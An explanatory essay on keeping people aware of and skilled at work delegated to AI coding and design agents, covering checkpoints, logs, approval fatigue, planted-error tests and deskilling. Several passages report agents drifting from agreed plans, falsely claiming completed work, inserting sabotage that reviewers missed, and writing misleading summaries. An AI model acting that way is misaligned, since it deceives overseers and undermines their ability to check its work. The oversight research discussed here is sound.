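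The person and the machine first need a shared breakdown of the job into tasks and smaller tasks. Miller and Parasuraman's prototype, Playbook, applied the idea of a sports team's set plays to planning missions for uncrewed aircraft. An operator could call a whole play and let the software work out the details, or open the play and decide some of them personally. With such an interface, the booking team could open "book an appointment", find "decide what an appointment contains" underneath it, and specify the blood test and the scan, while leaving the spacing of the buttons to the agent.

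Current agents already offer part of this flexibility because they accept instructions in ordinary language at any level of detail. But an empty chat box doesn't show how the job breaks down, so the team has to work out which parts need instructions. A team that believes appointments are simple won't write instructions about them. Miller and Parasuraman's paper is mainly a design proposal, so it explains how flexible delegation could keep people aware but is weak evidence that it does.

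### Plans, checkpoints and batches

An agent can present a plan before it starts, when changes take the least work. The booking team would see a list of steps, such as drawing the flow, building the screens and writing the code that locks a slot, and could rewrite, reorder or delete any of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examines one such system, Magentic-UI, in which a person and an agent draft the plan together. The person can then watch the agent use a web browser and step in.

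How much the team learns from an agent's plan depends on its wording. A step like "build the slot picker" hides the mistake about appointments, but the researcher would immediately object to "store each appointment as one slot with one doctor." The team could therefore ask the agent to list its assumptions about the hospital as well as the steps it plans to take.

Checkpoints come later, when the agent has produced something to review. Suppose the agent stops after drawing the flow and before building any screens. The researcher sees that patients go straight from choosing a doctor to confirming a time, and asks where the blood test goes. The team only has to redraw a diagram. If the agent had already written the code, they would also have to change the database, the calendar and the reminders.

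Developers seem to like this arrangement. In the survey that Shukla and colleagues ran before building Hedwig, 11 of 21 respondents wanted an agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened. They also cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 81% of 48 people preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end. These figures don't measure how much people learn from the checkpoints, which could be little even for those who prefer them.

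A checkpoint also has to come before the agent makes a consequential change. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a person in the loop has no real control if they get the wrong evidence or arrive after the change. If the agent has already texted 3,000 patients about their new appointments, the team can reject the final report but can't unsend the messages.

Batch review presents an agent's related changes together. The ten-minute slot hold, for example, affects the database, the calendar, the on-screen warning and the confirmation email, and these four edits may be far apart in a list sorted by file name. If the agent finishes the whole feature and presents the edits together, the designer sees the limit next to the warning and can ask for twenty minutes in both places. Mitchell and colleagues recommend batches for this reason but don't test them. However, a large batch lets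 someone approve thirty decisions with one click.

### Action logs and reversible changes

An action log records the files an agent opened, the commands it ran and the changes it made. The booking team can read it during the work or months later, but can't change the design through it. Logs are most useful for tracing a problem to its source. When patients turn up in September without their blood tests, the team can use the log to find when the agent set up single-slot appointments and who approved them.

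People can't read everything in an agent's log as it appears. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate from Anthropic that a single request leads to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output. Reading that output takes more than 13 minutes at a typical speed of 238 words a minute, so someone running three agents would fall behind almost immediately.

Long and colleagues' system condenses the logs into a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones are waiting for an answer. It also has a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on others. Sixteen developers used several agents at once to make small changes to two apps, working on one app with the system and the other without it. With the system, they finished 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at a time.

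The developers also said they were more aware of what was going on, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment did not test what they knew about the code or require them to review it. A dashboard can evidently help people notice which agent needs them, but this experiment does not show that the developers understood what the agents had built.

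Endsley's warning about self-rated awareness can apply to coding agents too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. Participants missed 43 of 71 hidden defects, even though they had been told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5.

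Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Their answers about how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, because those who felt they had been more careful than usual were more likely to have caught the defect. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, but skill in Python did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people.

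Reversible changes limit the damage when people lose track of an agent's work. If the agent saves a copy of the service before each change, the team can restore yesterday's calendar after finding a problem. This reduces the harm from a late discovery but doesn't help the team find the problem sooner. Undoing changes can also cause problems. In one of Yan's cases, an agent put unsaved work at risk by reversing its edits.

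Some actions, such as sending texts to patients, can't be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be reversed. The team could then read the text messages closely and only glance at reversible changes, such as a change of colour.

### Working on the same canvas

People working on a shared canvas can see the design take shape and change it while the agent is still working. Son, Kim and colleagues built an agent that draws in Figma one operation at a time (*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, 2026). A small character on the canvas shows where the agent is working, and people talk to it aloud. In the booking project, the designer might see the agent drawing a card for an appointment and add a second row for the blood test. The agent should then use two rows on the remaining cards.

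Ten professional designers tried an early version of the design agent Cleo, which could not tell their edits from its own. It sometimes undid what they had just drawn, and the designers this happened to stopped intervening. The next version records who changed what, and revises its plan when a designer's edit conflicts with the plan or points in a new direction. Twelve other designers used this version for two web design tasks and discussed recordings of their work with the researchers on another day.

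The designers made 255 requests. During 34% of them, they worked on the canvas at the same time as the agent, for example by finishing one of its remaining tasks or copying a half-finished screen to develop separately. They watched the agent during 70% of requests, left it alone for at least part of the time during 69%, and stopped it early in 7%. These figures overlap because a designer could do several of these things during one request.

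Watching helped designers notice problems. In 11% of requests, they acted because the agent had misunderstood the task, and in 15% because its work was not good enough. One designer in the earlier test said, "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening." That is only perception, the first of Endsley's levels. The designer may still not know why the button is there or what happens when two patients press it at once.

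The study by Son and colleagues shows that designers will take part in an agent's work if the agent respects their edits. It is a reasonable guess that they also understand the design better, since they make some of the decisions themselves. But the study did not test what the designers knew about the finished pages, plant mistakes for them to find, or compare them with designers who only reviewed finished work.

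The method also relies on the agent working slowly enough for people to follow. Son and colleagues acknowledge that people may go back to reviewing finished designs if an agent completes requests almost instantly. An agent could pause between stages to let people catch up, but this would add checkpoints to the canvas, along with the problems checkpoints have.

### A map of the changing code

A canvas can't show an agent's work on a database, so *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a map of the code instead. The map has about eight boxes, each representing something the software does, connected by labelled arrows. A box blinks while the agent is working on the related files, and stays highlighted after a change until the person's next request. People can open a box for details or use it to ask for a change.

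A map of the booking service might have boxes for the calendar, slot holds, reminders and blood tests. When the agent doubles the length of interpreter appointments, the calendar box lights up but the blood-test box does not. Seeing this could prompt someone to ask whether the test still happens before the consultation.

The researchers randomly assigned 16 developers to use a coding agent either through chat alone or through chat and the map. Everyone made three successive changes to a text-formatting program, with 15 minutes for each, then answered questions about how it worked. This is the only 2026 system described here whose test directly measured people's understanding.

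| Median result | Chat and map | Chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features they had asked for (out of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| How parts of the program relate (out of 18) | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Where exactly the code is (out of 5) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Extra time on later tasks compared with the first | 0.4 min | 4.5 min |
| Trust in the agent (4 to 20) | 17 | 18 |

The main measure, in the first row, shows almost no difference between the groups. Both did badly, earning little more than a third of the points for features they had requested within the past hour. The map group did better on relationships and worse on locations, which would be a good trade because a search can find a location in seconds. But with eight people in each group, both differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in pace is clearer, although the researchers had not planned to look for it.

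Participants could still look at the map while answering, so they may have read some of the relationships off the screen. This makes the test more like one in which a pilot's displays stay on than a freeze test, in which they go blank. That is realistic for a team that always has the map open, but it does not show what people would remember without it, such as in a meeting with the hospital.

Every participant passed all the software tests in all three tasks, so Chou and colleagues would have seen no problem if they had measured only task success. All eight people with the map admitted accepting at least some changes without really checking them.

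### Approval fatigue

Most of these mechanisms require someone's attention when the agent asks. Suppose the booking team can spend an hour a day supervising its agent. If the agent asks permission 300 times a day, the team has 12 seconds for each request. Requests this frequent tire people until they approve automatically, which researchers call approval fatigue. If the agent stops only ten times, the team has six minutes for each request, but the agent does far more between stops, so the team loses touch with the work and has more to catch up on.

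Many people approve agents' permission requests without reading them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users of AI agents said they read the requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

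Reading the approval prompt doesn't always help either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, so the booking team's researcher would have no basis for a decision.

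Field data suggest that as people gain experience reviewing AI agents' code, they approve it more often and comment on it less. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 30% to 37%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

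Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, but they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents were updated during the period. Better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less, so the data fit both explanations. Even in the later half, most reviews were not approvals, so reviewers were not simply approving whatever they received.

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed. They fixed it in one of 11 cases when they had completed one trouble-free task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that alertness may fade quickly, which would be a problem for rare checkpoints because they usually come after a long stretch in which nothing seems to have gone wrong.

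Warnings alone are not enough. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had inserted sabotage. Even when a monitoring program explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. Designers of prompts could borrow from cognitive forcing and make reviewers state their own view first, but tired reviewers have little energy for the extra effort.

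### Matching checkpoints to the importance of decisions

An agent could stop for important decisions and make the rest itself. The booking team would discuss what an appointment is and who can read patient records, while the agent would choose the shade of a button without telling them. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes a version of this that matches human involvement to a task's risk and complexity. It classes interface design as complex work of intermediate risk, for which AI might propose options and people decide.

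This is a sensible starting point, but "interface design" is too broad a category. It covers both choosing an icon and choosing whether a daughter can book for her mother. Someone has to sort the individual decisions, and if the agent does it, the worst mistakes may go unnoticed, because an agent that assumes an appointment is one slot has no reason to flag this as a decision.

Teams can avoid some of this with crude rules that need little judgement. The booking team could require the agent to stop before any change to the structure of stored data, to access rights or to messages that patients receive. The rule about stored data would catch the definition of an appointment even if nobody recognised its importance. Such fixed limits also fit the bounded autonomy that many of the 289 US adults surveyed for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) said they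 wanted.

Limits can also make hasty approvals safer. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* restricts each "Always Allow" to a particular boundary, so a designer who clicks it to dismiss a prompt about the icons folder would not also give the agent access to patient records.

Hedwig combines fixed limits with learning. A developer can write a rule, such as never editing the live settings, and Hedwig enforces it whatever the agent proposes. It scores all other proposed actions using 13 features, such as the size of the change, its relevance to security and how often the developer has refused similar changes. By default, actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 go ahead but appear in a summary for later inspection, and those below 0.20 make the agent stop and ask.

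Shukla and colleagues gave Hedwig 20 decisions by an invented, cautious developer, then had it complete two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. Another AI model judged that this developer would want to be asked about four of the changes. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, working from written instructions to be cautious, asked about two of the four. For an invented easygoing developer who needed no questions, Hedwig asked four and Claude Code asked none.

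Each arrangement ran only once, and no real person took part. The test examined whether Hedwig stops at suitable moments but did not measure awareness, satisfaction or fatigue. Shukla and colleagues say a user study should come next.

Such a study would need to watch for the effects of careless approval. Hedwig asks less often about the kinds of change that a developer has approved before, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. If the senior developer approves a run of database changes late one evening without reading them, Hedwig may reduce its supervision of later database changes. Hedwig also records how carefully people review, and they can withdraw permission for one type of change while keeping the rest, but they will do so only if they notice that Hedwig has been asking less often.

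Commercial products are moving in the same direction. Claude Code has an Auto mode, introduced partly to reduce approval fatigue, that uses a model to determine whether to ask the user. This should result in fewer pointless prompts, but it also makes the user's understanding of the project depend on what the model selects as worth mentioning.

### When plans and summaries don't match the work

People who rely on an agent's plan need the agent to follow it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers start supervising an agent as early as the planning stage. Mitchell and colleagues highlight their finding that experienced developers treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

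That trust is often misplaced. In accounts collected by Park and colleagues, developers described agents that reinterpreted an agreed plan, changed its criteria or took on extra work. Permission settings don't prevent this, because an agent can do more than its user asked without doing anything the settings forbid. Agents' final reports can also be wrong. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

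Suppose the booking team approves a plan that includes testing what happens when two patients book the same slot at once. The agent's test database accepts only one connection, so the agent makes the two bookings one after the other. The agent then writes "slot locking tested" in its summary. After reading this, the team wrongly believes that simultaneous bookings were tested. The team might have been better off with no summary, because someone might then have asked about the test.

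Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking agents' summaries against the raw action logs. In this case the log would show two bookings several seconds apart. Software could do much of the comparison and also list any changed files that the plan did not mention. The log has to come from a program that the agent can't edit, or it is no more reliable than the agent's summary. Even Vibe-GUIDE's map, which is based on the code itself, depends on a language model to name the boxes and draw the arrows.

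Another suggestion is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether reviewers catch them. This tests awareness much more directly than a satisfaction survey, and it may help reviewers improve. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second, although practice could account for some of the gain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff instead of improving the process.

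Comparing an agent's plans, logs and summaries can reveal differences between what it did and what it reported, but not a bad assumption that it followed and reported accurately. If an agent designing a hospital booking service wrongly assumes that each appointment is one slot, its plan, code and summary can all agree. To find the mistake, the team has to compare the service with how the hospital works, for example by asking a booking clerk to arrange a blood test, a scan and a consultation for the same patient.

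## Ways to keep skills in use

People have to use a skill to keep it. Reading all of an agent's plans and logs doesn't give a designer practice at drawing user flows. Researchers have tested several ways to encourage practice, mostly with school mathematics, short decision tasks and flight simulators. Other proposals would suit design teams better, but nobody has yet tested them in that setting.

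### Telling people how they use an assistant

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people hand over less work when software shows them how much they are handing over. They had 704 adults in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six more without AI. One group also practised without AI. The other four practised with an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only when asked.

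Two of these groups also received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how the person had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The message did not include advice to ask for less help. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, earned more points for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer was worth 10 points if the person had used no AI or had received only general guidance from it, 5 if the AI had given an intermediate result, and 1 if it had given the complete answer.

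| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Final problems solved without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| Assistant only | 18% | 62% |
| Assistant and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| Assistant and points | 15% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback asked for fewer answers and scored five or six percentage points higher on the final problems than comparable groups without it. The researchers had predicted both effects, so they used one-sided tests, which check for a change only in the predicted direction. Both effects were statistically significant, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the improvement in final scores just includes zero, so that finding needs to be replicated.

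People who received the feedback did not clearly score higher than the group that had practised without AI. People with only the assistant did not score significantly lower than that group either, so there was little harm for the feedback to undo. Maier and colleagues think the harm may have been limited because people had to ask explicitly for an answer. Fewer than 40% of those with only the assistant ever did so, whereas most AI users in one of Liu and colleagues' fraction trials mainly wanted answers. An assistant that explains by default before giving answers may therefore preserve the benefits of practice even without feedback.

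Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for complete answers. After getting one, people asked for the next 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. But feedback did not make them better at predicting their own test scores. The points mainly made people use the assistant less and did not improve the final scores.

A design agent could give similar feedback, such as "I drew your last nine flows, and you changed the wording in two." The hospital booking team's designer might agree that this is too little practice but still ask the agent to draw a tenth. Participants in the experiment expected a test without AI, while a designer on deadline usually has no such test to prepare for. The test also immediately followed a short practice session, so it does not show whether the feedback preserves a skill over months.

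### Assistants that guide without giving answers

Another approach is to have the assistant give guidance instead of solutions. In the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with this kind of tutor avoided a later loss. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, reports that they did 127% better during practice than students without AI, but no better on the later exam. A school that looked only at practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much the tutor taught.

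Guidance can work better in some settings. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI tutor that followed good teaching practice outperformed an active classroom lesson. However, this result does not show that using the tutor is better than solving problems alone.

According to studies that Maier and colleagues cite, however, withholding answers can discourage less skilled learners and make them more dependent on the system, and some people get around the restrictions. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer learning modes that emphasise guiding questions, but anyone who wants a finished answer can usually get one elsewhere. For example, the booking team's senior developer is unlikely to keep using an agent that withholds answers when a release is due on Friday.

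This approach suits the junior developer better, especially if the team sets aside time for learning. Asking good questions may matter more than withholding help. In a creative task that Maier and colleagues describe, an AI that used questions to draw out people's own ideas preserved idea quality and their sense of ownership, although the work felt harder. An agent could ask the junior, "What happens if the patient closes the page before confirming?" This question is more specific than the fixed block of advice that seemed to harm later performance on word puzzles in Kumar and colleagues' study.

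### Making people think before they accept an answer

Cognitive forcing makes people reason before they accept a machine's suggestion. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a rule that doctors consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) extends it to the plans an AI presents before helping someone write.

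*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of giving AI advice to people choosing which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These people accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. But they gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best, so a company that chooses features by user satisfaction would probably remove them.

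Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), cited by Maier and colleagues, found that such measures can reduce excessive reliance on language models but rarely lead people to rely on them the right amount. Someone who rejects more suggestions overall will also reject more good ones, which is a bigger problem when most of an agent's work is correct.

AI can also improve people's decisions without helping them learn. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) had people make similar decisions about food. People who chose first and then saw a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but did not learn. In another experiment, people who received only an explanation and had to work out the choice themselves made better decisions and also learned. This suggests that a design agent might teach more by listing what patients need before an appointment than by showing a finished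 flow, even if the designer has already drawn their own.

### Returning to manual control

People can also take back an automated task for a while. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), people monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks by hand. Some took over the engine task for ten minutes partway through, then returned it to the automation. Afterwards, they noticed more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

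Ten minutes of manual control probably refreshed people's attention, but that is too short to rebuild a lost skill. Volz and colleagues' flight-planning experiment, in which people alternated between manual and automated work, is more relevant to skill. Neither experiment shows how much manual work a designer would need.

A pilot can take over from an autopilot more easily than a designer can take over a half-finished booking service, because the designer first has to find out what the agent has done, which may take a day. It would be more practical for the designer to do a complete piece of work without the agent, such as the screens for cancelling an appointment, from the first sketch to the test with patients. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotations of this kind, in which people move between versions of a task with and without AI.

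### Sketching first or trying to beat the agent

Designers could finish their own sketch before seeing the agent's. The booking team's designer might spend 20 minutes drawing a flow and noting the assumptions behind it, then open the agent's version. The designer practices deciding what comes next, and the agent's pictures cannot influence the first idea. If the designer's flow includes a blood test and the agent's does not, the team can find a question that nobody had thought to ask by comparing the two.

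Designers asked to sketch a flow before seeing the agent's could draw four boxes just to get past the prompt. Sketching first also may not help them learn from the agent's flow, since people in the food experiments who committed to a choice first did not learn from the advice that followed. Having to explain why the two flows differ may help more. A design team could test this by comparing designers who only review the agent's flow, designers who sketch first, and designers who sketch first and then explain the differences.

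*AI as a Sparring Partner* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes almost the opposite order, with AI as a friendly opponent that is neither too easy nor too hard for its user. In one exercise, people first ask the AI for a solution and then try to do much better, for example by making it more original or better suited to their region. The booking team's designer might improve on a generic flow by accounting for a clinic that opens only on Tuesdays.

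Sparring with the agent gives people practice in criticising and improving a design, but less in starting one. They may also fixate on the agent's version. A team might sketch first when it needs new ideas and spar with the agent when it wants to improve existing ones. Herrmann's proposal rests on a literature review that started with 650 papers and found only 16 that considered AI sparring partners in depth. Those 16 papers contain little about learning at work.

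An AI can also play a person who is hard to please. The junior developer could practise on a simulated patient who wants to cancel a scan but keep the consultation that follows it. The exercise is limited by the AI's information about the hospital, though. If the simulation also treats every appointment as a single slot, the junior will practise with the same false assumption.

Other interfaces would let people step into automated work briefly. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a party button that changes the heating for an evening without reprogramming the system. A similar control might let the designer take over one screen while the agent continues with the rest. According to the paper, nobody has yet designed a complete interface of this kind, and the benefit of stepping in has to outweigh the effort.

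Employers can also encourage or prevent the practice that keeps design skills in use. Herrmann (2026) argues in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* that a good job includes preparing, planning, carrying out and checking the work, and that companies must not leave people only marginal tasks. Designers whose managers count finished screens will probably soon stop sketching, even if the software recommends it.

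### Giving people some of the agent's tasks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that a system for dividing up work should occasionally give a person a task it would otherwise give to an agent, solely to maintain the person's skill. It also recommends that experts who judge an agent's work write down their reasons or describe how it might fail.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that tracks junior staff's progress and assigns tasks just beyond what each person can already do, which they consider better than having juniors watch an agent work. An agent provides templates at first and withdraws them as the person improves. On an appointment-booking system, a junior developer could begin with the message that appears when a slot is no longer available, move on to releasing abandoned holds, and eventually write the code that stops two patients from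 booking the same slot at once.

The idea is sensible but untested. The system would have to judge what the junior can do, and the finished code is a poor guide when an agent helped write it. A senior colleague may judge better after a short conversation. People also need some ordinary tasks to learn how the system normally behaves. Otherwise they are left with only the difficult cases that the agent can't handle, as Bainbridge warned.

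### Mitchell and colleagues' wider inventory

Mitchell and colleagues sort a longer list of measures into six groups. The examples from the booking team are illustrative.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Before approving a database change, the senior developer answers, "What assumption does this approval rest on?" |
| Decision design | The agent asks about who can read patient records but not about icons |
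| Behavioural monitoring | Software flags reviews that get shorter while the changes get larger |
| Training and exercises | The designer regularly designs a flow without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Two people share a long review and take fixed breaks |
| Role design | Someone who does not benefit from a quick release approves it |

Only some of these measures give people practice in design. Breaks and better roles may help people review carefully, but they do not teach design skills such as drawing a flow. Regular work without AI gives people that practice, which is why Mitchell and colleagues include rotation and unaided exercises. They also point out that measures such as breaks, rotation and planted errors do not depend on reviewers noticing that they are tired.

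The inventory recommends combining several measures, which is reasonable because tiredness, bad incentives and lack of practice are different problems. However, it organises proposals and does not show how well any combination works. A team that adopted all six groups of measures at once could use up much of the time the agent saves and would not know which measure had helped.

### Measuring review skill with planted errors

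Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a person who misses planted errors, which they call "canaries", could be given a break, rotated to other work or trained further. A team has to be careful about concluding from a few missed errors that someone needs any of these.

Suppose the booking team plants 20 errors in copies of the agent's work, such as a missing blood test or a reminder that goes to the wrong patient. Reviewers catch 14, or 70%. Their true detection rate could be higher or lower, because they might have been lucky or unlucky with these 20. One common way to estimate the range is the Wilson interval:

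interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of planted errors caught, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.70 and n = 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%.

| Planted errors | Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, first round | 14 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 20, six months later | 10 | 50% | 30% to 70% |
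| 100, first round | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| 100, six months later | 50 | 50% | 40% to 60% |

If the reviewers catch only 10 of another 20 errors six months later, their score has fallen by 20 percentage points. But the results are compatible with anything from an improvement of about 10 points to a decline of about 45, so the fall is a reason to look more closely but does not show that the reviewers have become worse. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 70% to 50%, the team would need about 93 errors in each round, which would take almost two years per round at one planted error a week.

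The formula also works only if the errors are separate tests of the same ability. If all 20 errors were missing blood tests, they would test only whether the reviewers know one fact about the hospital. The two rounds need errors of similar difficulty, and a reviewer who has heard about the first round may be unusually alert in the second. Teams should also count how often reviewers reject correct work, because someone who rejects everything will catch all 20 errors.

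Even a small test of design reviews is useful if the team discusses each problem that reviewers missed. If nobody notices that a patient's daughter cannot book an appointment for her mother, the team learns that its reviews can miss this kind of problem, even without calculating a percentage. The test measures only how well people review, so the team also needs to test how well they design from a new brief without AI.

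### What practice costs

Sketching each flow before the agent drafts it may be easier to sustain than giving up the agent for whole projects, because it takes less time. As an invented example, say a flow takes four days by hand and one day with an agent. Five flows take five days if the agent drafts them all, but eight if the designer draws one by hand. Sketching for an hour before each of the five would add only five hours. Sketching leaves out the later work of fitting everything on a phone, so a designer who needs that skill will still have to complete a screen by hand occasionally.

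The hospital also pays for practice that may mainly benefit a future employer, since the junior developer could spend a year learning to lock slots properly and then leave. Each company therefore has a reason to leave the training to others, even if all of them will need experienced reviewers later.

Herrmann notes that companies can also use less reliable AI and have people make up for its weaknesses, which keeps people's knowledge in use. Giving the hospital a worse agent just to keep skills in use would be hard to justify, since patients would suffer from any mistakes that reviewers missed. Having people work by hand on a copy of the project is safer.

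Measuring skill can also turn into surveillance of staff. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a measure can stop being useful once people try to score well on it. If bonuses depend on finding planted errors, reviewers will learn to look for the kinds of errors the tester tends to plant. A team can reduce the risk by keeping individual results private and discussing only the errors. Feedback about a designer's use of an agent could also go only to that designer.

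Some practice will turn out to be unnecessary. Agents may become so good at a task that people no longer need to do it or check it closely, and the hours spent practicing it would have been better spent with patients. But waiting for proof of deskilling is also risky. In Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, the researcher Jacob Sherson says that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". When it is unclear whether a skill will still be needed, practice that takes little time is a reasonable compromise.

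### Choosing which design skills to keep

Teams should practise a skill if they need it to recognise a bad result. Tsipursky describes a study of 758 knowledge workers in which AI improved work on 18 tasks that suited it. On another problem, chosen to be beyond the AI's abilities, people with AI were less likely to find the right answer than people without it. Today's agents could probably solve that problem, but they will still get others wrong, and teams will need someone who can recognise a wrong answer even when it is polished.

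Maintaining skills and awareness also becomes much more important when an error requires a person to take over promptly, as *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) notes. The team can spend a week relearning how to draw icons, but when two patients arrive for the same appointment, it needs someone who already understands how slots work.

Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Communications of the ACM, suggests that people should always be able to verify a calculation, write clearly and analyse information, because they must account for their actions. For designers, a similar minimum would include being able to explain whom a design serves and why it works the way it does.

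Applied to the booking team, these criteria might lead to the following choices.

| Skill | Why keep it or let it go | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what patients and clerks need | The agent may lack this information, and its tests can repeat a false assumption | Everyone, on every project |
| Working out a flow and its exceptions | The designer needs it to judge the agent's flow | A sketch before most agent drafts |
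| Reasoning about two bookings at once | Mistakes are hard to see and may need an urgent repair | At least two developers, several times a year |
| Arranging a crowded screen | Faults are often visible, but some appear only when patients use it | One screen by hand now and then |
| Cutting out photographs or remembering exact commands | Mistakes are easy to see, and people can relearn the skill quickly | Only if someone enjoys it or needs it elsewhere |

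Not everyone has to keep every skill, but relying on one person is dangerous, as the accounting firm found. The hospital would face the same problem if its senior developer resigned and nobody else could reason about simultaneous bookings.

The choices also depend on the person's experience. An experienced designer may need only an occasional exercise to maintain a skill, but a junior has to practise enough to acquire it, so juniors should do by hand some tasks that seniors can safely delegate. The team should review the list when it changes agents, because a new agent may handle simultaneous bookings well but make mistakes in something that nobody has practised for a year.
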